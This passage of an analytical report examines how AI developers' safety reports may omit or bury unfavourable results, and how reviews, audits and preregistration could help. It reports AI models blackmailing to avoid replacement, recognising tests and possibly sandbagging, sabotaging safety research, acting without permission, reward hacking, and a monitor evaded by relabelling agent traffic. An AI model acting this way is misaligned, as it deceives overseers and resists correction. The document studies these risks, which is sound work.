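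Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the practice "benchmaxxing", by which they meant rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while the settings and grading are still changing. Some of the five edits helped Anthropic's models, although TNW thought that most favoured Astra. Ordinary corrections should go in both directions about equally often, but five edits are too few to tell whether these were ordinary corrections.

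The most direct way to check for selective reporting is to run the missing tests. If a developer leaves results out for reasons unrelated to the scores, its model should do about as well on the missing tests as on the published ones, compared with similar models. Suppose outsiders ran ten missing tests, and the model fell below its usual standing on eight or more. If it were equally likely to land above or below that standing on each test, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on a released model, but they can't run an uplift trial on an unreleased version, where a concealed result could matter most.

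## How outside experts have read particular system cards and safety cases

Some specialists publish detailed objections to a developer's report even when they can't run the missing tests themselves. Their comments show what an informed reader notices, but not how much that reader discounts the results, because critics seldom write down how safe they thought the model was before they opened the report. Specialists also read more closely than most people, and those who find nothing wrong have less reason to write.

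It isn't always clear whether an objection concerns selective reporting or the quality of a test. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* discusses PaLM, an early Google language model. A reader who trusted the announcement would have ranked PaLM above GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that specialists came to consider better for most purposes. One important reason was that PaLM often did worse when prompted to work through a problem in steps, a method that helps most models. A comparison that omits this method makes PaLM look better. The omission is selective reporting if Google tried both methods and chose the better-looking result, and incomplete testing if it never tried both. The article warns against assuming deliberate deception, because measuring a model's performance is hard.

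Other critics accept the published results and dispute what the developer concluded from them.

### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* in June 2025. His main objection was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results meant a model was safe, especially for biological and cyber threats.

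In its report on o3, OpenAI claimed that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its threshold for high risk. Its evidence was four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability, or at least failed to rule one out. OpenAI had not said how it reached its conclusion or what result would have changed it.

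A reader who worried only about hidden results would have missed the problem, because the results on the page already pointed the other way.

Stein-Perlman objected instead to the quality of Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but he thought the company had failed to bring out the model's full ability in at least one test.

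Some practices changed over the following months, though there is no evidence that his essay was the cause. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as high-risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way its threshold describes. OpenAI therefore no longer had to explain why strong results were compatible with low risk. In October, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and still recommended more transparency where developers disclosed little.

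That month Anthropic also published a full argument about one kind of risk and let an outside organisation review it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The argument appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative against the interests of the people it works for. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

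By November 2026, METR (2026) had listed five reviews of this kind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology in the fourth review but affirmed that the risk was low.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
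| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Agreed that the risk is low, but questioned the methodology |
| November 2026 | AI has not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress | Estimated that the pace had roughly doubled by October |

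In the March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. Opus 4.6 may have recognised some of the tests and behaved better because of it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they had missed other misbehaviour too.

Even a few known misses can help readers estimate how many remain unknown. Suppose a developer's tests find 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and outsiders searching independently find ten. If eight of those ten are already on the developer's list, the tests seem to catch about 80% of what exists, which suggests a total of about 25 kinds, with about three still undiscovered. If only two are on the list, the tests seem to catch about 20%, which suggests a total of about 100, with about 72 undiscovered. In both cases, the total and the undiscovered number are underestimated if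 the developer and the outsiders tend to overlook the same things.

Anthropic later conceded much of the point about test recognition. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as Kumari describes it, the company said it was building more realistic test scenarios from real internal transcripts and planned to keep some arguments that don't depend on such tests, such as those based on monitoring a model after deployment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still thinks alignment tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them look. It argues that models probably recognise tests of whether they can misbehave covertly and could deliberately do badly on them.

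### Agreeing with the claim but not the evidence

The May 2026 review is the most useful for understanding how experts discount. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people inside the company used Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

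A small survey can miss a lot of disagreement. If a company asks 20 employees whether a model could do their job and all 20 say no, then at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 14% of the whole staff might still say yes.

METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a no. The mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but one error isn't enough to show bias. METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed full automation of research but overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research before then.

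METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that it trusted the report. To measure how much experts discount a developer's evidence, a researcher would need to ask them what they would conclude from that evidence alone.

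Most of METR's objections in these two reviews are about the quality of the tests and the reasoning. METR was less exposed to selective reporting than an ordinary reader because it saw nonpublic material, although Anthropic still chose what to share.

### When the outsider sees more than the reader

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said it did not believe that AI was already speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it invited METR to check. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, training data and interviews. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

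Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the review that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold. But her conclusion doesn't prove the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it. METR's estimate describes October, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two of the unreleased models in METR's analysis finished training between August and October. METR's range also includes speeds well below double.

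In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a reader who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. Including the unreleased models made that reading hard to sustain and raised the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's main index from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9 times. A reader of the public scores would have had the right general idea but underestimated the change.

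Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning before publication. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but the public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR admitted that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Readers should probably give more weight to METR's conclusion than to the evidence they can see, because METR reached its conclusion before the redactions. They still can't check whether METR reasoned well, and the missing analysis of what might slow progress could matter to someone predicting the next year.

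This is also one of the few cases where anyone recorded their expectations beforehand. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Rodriguez says the report changed some experts' minds. These readers evidently revised their beliefs a lot based on evidence they could only partly see, perhaps because the finding came from an outsider and contradicted the company's claims.

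### Bad news beneath a reassuring headline

A developer can publish an unfavourable result where few people will notice it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found examples of this when it compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the main findings.

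The card reports a test by the British government's AI institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, for example by undermining an attempt to evaluate it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all these results, but under a reassuring headline. CAISS considered them the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

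This objection concerns what Anthropic chose for the headline, since the card includes the results. CAISS found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common across the industry. The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

CAISS also objected that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or configurations that customers can't use. Outsiders therefore lack the easiest way to check whether Anthropic picked favourable results, though this doesn't show that it did.

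Two of the criticisms were specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. Customers might therefore get worse results than the card led them to expect, even if every score in it was accurate.

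CAISS found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. Anthropic had become less open than before on one point but was still more open than the other two companies.

Another reader found a similar problem in Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of Anthropic's assessment of known chemical and biological threats. Anthropic had discovered that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had had a gap for 11 months. The company didn't know about the gap when it made the earlier, more favourable assessment, so being more candid at the time would not have corrected the error.

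thezvi complained about the reasoning in the same report. At several points, he wrote, Anthropic essentially conceded his objections and then left its conclusions unchanged. He also thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats, although he understood the argument that they weren't catastrophic enough to qualify.

### Candour and silence in 2025

Critics can find bad news only if a developer publishes it, so how they respond may affect what developers publish next. Two releases in 2025 provide a rough comparison.

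In May, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model, working as an assistant at a company, learned from emails that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and the card described it in only a short passage. Fortune and many other outlets led with the threat.

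In July, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called xAI possibly the worst offender among companies behaving irresponsibly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic also publicly criticised the release, though both worked for competitors. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

The critics mostly took xAI's silence as a sign that the company had been irresponsible, not that Grok 4 had failed particular tests. That was reasonable, since xAI might not have run the tests at all. Safety testers soon found that the model would give detailed instructions for making the nerve agents tabun and VX, so some of the later criticism was a reaction to this finding and not to the missing report.

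Transformer was kinder to OpenAI, which had disclosed a danger. The same article covered the launch of ChatGPT Agent, which answered four of ten questions on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. It credited OpenAI with precautions such as checking biology requests more strictly. But the headline was about the danger, and the article praised the safeguards more than the disclosure.

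Anthropic's experience suggests that candour can bring bad publicity, at least when the result makes a good story. A month after launching Opus 4, the company ran similar blackmail scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail at high rates. Anyone who had concluded from the May headlines that Claude was unusually dangerous had treated the lack of published results for other models as evidence that those models were safer.

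Neither case shows how the disclosures affected sales or public trust. Thezvi reproduced a list in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included the company's reports and long model cards among safety measures that had been commercially costly. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and the list also includes much larger sacrifices, such as delaying the general release of Mythos-class models for months. We can't tell how much of the cost came from the reports.

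### From claim to evidence in a safety case

Stein-Perlman and METR both complained about a gap between results and conclusion. A safety case is supposed to close this gap by making the developer write out every step. A case for training a new model might work like this:

1. The main claim is that the company can train the model without serious harm to anyone outside.
2. The argument divides this into smaller claims. One might be that the model can't get out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Another might be that staff would notice an attempt in time to stop it.
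3. Each smaller claim needs evidence. For the sandbox, this might be that a team of strong AI models spent two weeks trying to escape and failed.
4. A further argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. The new model may be more capable than the ones that tried to escape, so their failure isn't enough on its own.

Developers can easily skip the argument that links test results to a safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British safety researchers Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan criticise a published template for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test results.

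Writing out the steps also shows how many smaller claims the main claim depends on. If there are five, each 90% likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is only 59%, so a reader who finds each one convincing may still have good reason to doubt the main claim.

The evidence a safety case needs depends on how capable the model is. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argued when it began work on safety cases that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer could then make its case by using tests to show that its model lacked those abilities. For a much more capable model, it has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misbehave. The second is especially hard to show by testing. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses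 has about a 90% chance of not doing it in 1,000 tests, but it will do it about 100 times in a million real uses.

### The Nimrod safety case

Older industries have learned that a safety case can be elaborate and still be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent one would have caught the danger.

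BAE Systems, the contractor, did most of the work on the Nimrod safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that led to the crash, and concealed from its customer how many remained when it handed the work over. Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

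METR used a milder version of the same reasoning when it said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence against frequent problems, but it does little to rule out rare ones.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made a more general criticism in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The bias doesn't require dishonesty. An author who stops looking after finding enough support has nothing unfavourable to conceal, but readers still receive a one-sided selection of the evidence.

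Greenblatt has made a related objection to safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development until the system is retired. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision that someone has already made. They think AI developers risk this when they write the case after building the model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made while designing it, not merely because it passed its tests.

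Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to change what authors look for. Feakins and colleagues note that some AI researchers now recommend reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, although the British Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

Defenders of safety cases also say that an explicit argument makes gaps visible. The May 2026 METR review supports this claim. Because Anthropic had set out its argument about automated research, METR could see that the argument covered full automation but not acceleration before that point. Joshua Clymer, who helped bring safety cases to frontier AI, expects them to be valuable mostly because writing them helps researchers think more clearly.

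But when a developer publishes its argument, readers can spot missing reasoning more easily than missing evidence. METR could notice a possibility that Anthropic had failed to consider, but a reader of the Nimrod safety case could not have noticed any test that BAE Systems had run and never mentioned. If a case says that a team of AI models failed to escape a sandbox, the reader also needs to know whether other teams tried and succeeded.

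An experiment could test how well reviewers notice missing results and missing reasoning. Researchers could remove one unfavourable result and one necessary step of reasoning, then give some reviewers a list of the remaining test results and others a safety case built from those results. If defenders of safety cases are right, reviewers of the safety case should find the missing step more often. It is less clear whether they would suspect that a result was missing, and a polished argument might even make them less likely to ask about it.

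### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed using structured safety documents to decide whether a model's training should continue. Developers would have to produce these documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Developers normally write about safety when they release a model, but that summer's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown that a model can do damage before release. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

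The proposal covers technical safeguards, management and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which training must stop. They would keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents did. A live monitoring system would alert a staff member and automatically pause a run before it caused harm. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or by customers.

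Several of the measures would make it harder for an author to collect only supporting evidence. A stopping level set in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. Records that can't be altered would let an investigator find attempts that a summary left out. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists worst-case stress tests and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Pre-mortems are close to Leveson's advice to argue that the system is unsafe.

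thezvi thought the full set of guidelines would be far better than existing practice, but not enough to count as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the reliance on lists of identified risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Otherwise a company could report few incidents from a model that often tried to cause them.

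Under the guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a training run. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, because the three approvers are all senior managers. Their approval should reassure an outsider only if they sometimes refuse it. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. The cancellation shows that bad results can stop a release, which is some evidence about how the company would treat a training run.

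By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training systems. The company also engaged outside assessors to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that no model tried to do so during internal use. Apollo will see training records and behaviour that the monitoring systems flagged, so it may find results that a safety case left out.

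## Reporting rules and outside checks that could reduce the discount

Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI lets an outsider look for results that a safety case left out. Under other proposals, developers would say how many tests they ran, commit to a test before running it, publish more results, or face a penalty for leaving some out. Any of these could make reports less selective, so readers would need to discount them less. Researchers have done far less work on whether readers would then apply the right discount.

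### Stating how many tests were run

A reader who knows that a score is the best of ten can correct for it. OpenAI disclosed this kind of detail when it added "within four attempts" to one of Astra's scores. Developers could also report how many prompts, harnesses and training snapshots they tried, which they rarely do.

The right correction also depends on how much the scores vary. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average if the standard deviation is 1 point, and about 15 points too high if it is 10. Developers should report the spread as well as the number of runs, or list every score, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

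Developers can also choose which test runs to count. A company that tried 40 prompts on an early snapshot and then ran the final model once could truthfully report a single run. Outsiders could not dispute this without records of the earlier work. A tamper-proof log of test runs, like the records OpenAI has proposed for training, would let an auditor check the count.

The urn game suggests that readers would use the number, since students who knew how many balls the reporter had drawn adjusted in the right direction, though not by enough. But Farina and colleagues didn't compare them with students who weren't told the number, so we can't say how much the information made their beliefs more accurate.

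### Fixing the test in advance

Medical researchers often register a trial publicly before it starts. An AI developer could similarly publish a plan before testing that specifies the model version, the tests, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If the developer then reported every registered result, readers could accept those results with little discount. This would help most with moderate results, which readers must discount most when the developer may have picked the best of many.

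Registration also exposes omissions. If a developer registers twelve tests and publishes nine, anyone can ask about the other three. The developer could also state in the plan what result would change its conclusion. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had not stated this for o3.

A developer can get round preregistration by testing in private first. Suppose it tries ten benchmarks, registers the one on which its model did best, and runs that one again. If the model's true strength varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 8 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 6, the best private score will be about 15 points above the model's average level. The rerun will remove the gain from luck, but the new score will still be about 10 points above that level because the developer chose a benchmark that suits its model. A reader who cares about that benchmark can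 accept the new score, but one who wants to know how good the model is in general still needs to discount it by about 10 points.

A rule fixed in advance can also turn out to be a bad one. For example, METR's standard way of scoring cheating gave a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR distrusted. A sensible plan therefore has to let developers depart from the rule if they explain why, but a developer could use such departures to report results selectively again.

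Publishing the full plan might reveal test questions that the developer needs to keep private. The developer could instead first publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the plan's text, and then release the plan with the results. If the developer had changed the plan in the meantime, it would no longer match the code.

OpenAI's early explanation of its preferred ARC-AGI-3 harness was a weaker step than registration because it did not commit the company to reporting a fixed set of results.

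Nobody appears to have tested how people read registered AI results. In principle, registration should help naive readers even if they have never heard of it, because they can take a fairly chosen result at face value without being misled. Suspicious readers need to know about it, because if they keep applying their usual discount, they will trust the developer too little.

### Templates for fuller reports

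A reporting template lists the information that developers and evaluators should include. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for AI evaluations of any kind. Evaluators must report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

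Staufer and colleagues used the template to score 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any information on the last of these. Reports by outside evaluators and government institutes averaged about 1.0 across all items, compared with about 0.8 for developers' reports.

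These scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not the work's quality. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. None of the six main headings covers results the developer left out, so a company could complete a card perfectly for one flattering test without mentioning nine others. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's claims are hard to verify and that evaluators often lack the time to complete one.

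A completed disclosure template can help readers judge a favourable result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. Under this standard, the nonprofit SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra's biology capabilities before release, and that it received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

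Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance each day of finding a dangerous ability if the model has one. It would find the ability 34% of the time in four days and 88% of the time in 20. If the evaluator finds nothing, a reader who started out undecided should be 60% confident that the model lacks the ability after four days of testing, and 89% confident after 20.

Few readers are likely to reason this way. Staufer and colleagues interviewed experts who said policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read evaluation reports closely. The researchers did not test whether Audit Cards change what anyone believes. In Farina and colleagues' simulation, requiring disclosure of a single result barely improved readers' accuracy. Templates that call for several results may help more, unless the developer has hundreds to choose from.

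### Audits and levels of assurance

Outside auditors can look for results that a reporting template doesn't cover. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
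| AAL-2 | See more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

How much a reader worries about concealment should depend on the audit's assurance level (AAL). An AAL-4 audit should remove nearly all of that worry, but nobody can carry one out yet. A company could truthfully call its model "independently audited" at any level, so readers need to know which level the audit reached.

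Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined said what would make its findings obsolete.

A company might also look for a lenient auditor. The proposal would limit this through standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for an oversight body that can revoke auditors' accreditation.

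Little evidence shows that audits make people more confident in a company, and greater confidence isn't necessarily more accurate. A label that raised trust equally in careful and careless developers would not help readers tell them apart, so an experiment would need to include both and check whether readers' confidence rises only in the careful ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who work at the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They could see many of the results that the developer didn't publish, including those from snapshots saved during training, which can differ greatly from the final results. While OpenAI was training o3, for example, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from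 2% to over 20%. Evaluators could also interview staff to check whether the documents leave anything out.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so even on site they saw only part of the evidence.

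The terms of publication affect what the public learns. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for these terms and suggest that either kind of report could also come with an exit clause.

| Option | Who sees the findings | Who can redact or block them | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public information | The developer, and possibly others such as a government body | There is no public report | Nothing, not even that a review took place |
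| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, and possibly others | There are no public findings | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates |
| Summary report | The developer sees all of them and the public sees the main ones | The developer can ask for redactions, but the evaluator keeps editorial control | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations |
| Detailed report | The developer sees all of them and the public sees most | As for a summary report | The above, plus the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions |
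| Either report with an exit clause | The developer, and the public if the developer allows it | The developer can block the findings entirely | Only the purpose and dates if the developer blocks the findings |

The exit clause lets the developer block publication of the findings, so a missing report becomes evidence. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and a reader starts out 50% confident that a model is safe. If the agreement never allowed publication, learning only that a review took place shouldn't change her confidence. If the developer could have published the findings but blocked them, and it blocks only unfavourable ones, her confidence should fall to 11%. If it also blocks a quarter of favourable reports to protect secrets, her confidence should fall only to 28%. The public statement therefore needs to specify whether the agreement had an exit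 clause and whether the developer used it.

Readers may still be too trusting of a blocked report, as they were of hidden numbers in the secret-number game.

Redactions can also hide unfavourable findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Some findings are both unfavourable and security-sensitive, such as evidence that a safeguard fails. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions, which would help readers who can't see the missing text.

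The early reports did not fully meet this standard. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed description of the scope and terms, though the report discussed the significance of the redactions. METR's wider *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on the Anthropic pilot, acknowledged that some context was missing but did not mark every omission.

A developer that chooses when to commission reviews may also be selective about timing, inviting evaluators when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where that isn't feasible, unannounced visits would give a company less time to prepare its documents and staff.

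The closest evidence about readers comes from METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic's pace of progress, which reportedly changed some experts' minds. That does not show their new beliefs were more accurate.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Even with a good contract, an evaluator depends on the company for access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

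METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

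Outside evaluators can have commercial ties to the company they evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

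Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed, and requiring them to disclose conflicts. They also say evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, a condition the Accenture partnership may not meet. Excluding everyone with a connection would be impractical because the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

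Readers who learn of a conflict of interest still don't know how much it affected the findings. Disclosure may also make them too suspicious of the best work, as may have happened with the American doctors who read about company-funded trials.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan doesn't need a developer's permission to test models that are already public. The company says it funds these public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News. The published results can provide some evidence about its editorial control, but little about its funding.

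Gray Swan also does business with the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes it as a security provider to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Even if no developer pays for a particular public test, Gray Swan has reasons to avoid upsetting its customers.

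Gray Swan's results are evidence that customers and partners don't control everything it publishes, though they don't rule out subtler influence. OpenAI's models took the top four places for avoiding reward hacking, which might look suspicious given Kolter's position, but the two worst results that UA.News reports belong to Google DeepMind and xAI, which are also on Forbes' list. Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, yet it rated Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the most vulnerable model to indirect prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed.

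Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also claims that its researchers run each new release on their benchmarks and publish every result. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, but its main page listed 54 models for the chemical misuse test and only 20 for reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon, whose report is dated one day later, had eight. Gray Swan may have published every result it has, but it evidently hasn't published one for every model on every test. The gaps may have ordinary causes, such as new benchmarks or tests that don't suit a model. A reader comparing two models should use only the tests with published results for both.

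The tracker's change log raises another question about independence. An entry for December 2 mentions results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be scoring a model it helped modify. The same entry adds a credit for Meta to the reward hacking benchmark, but the main page does not describe Meta's contribution. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its tests.

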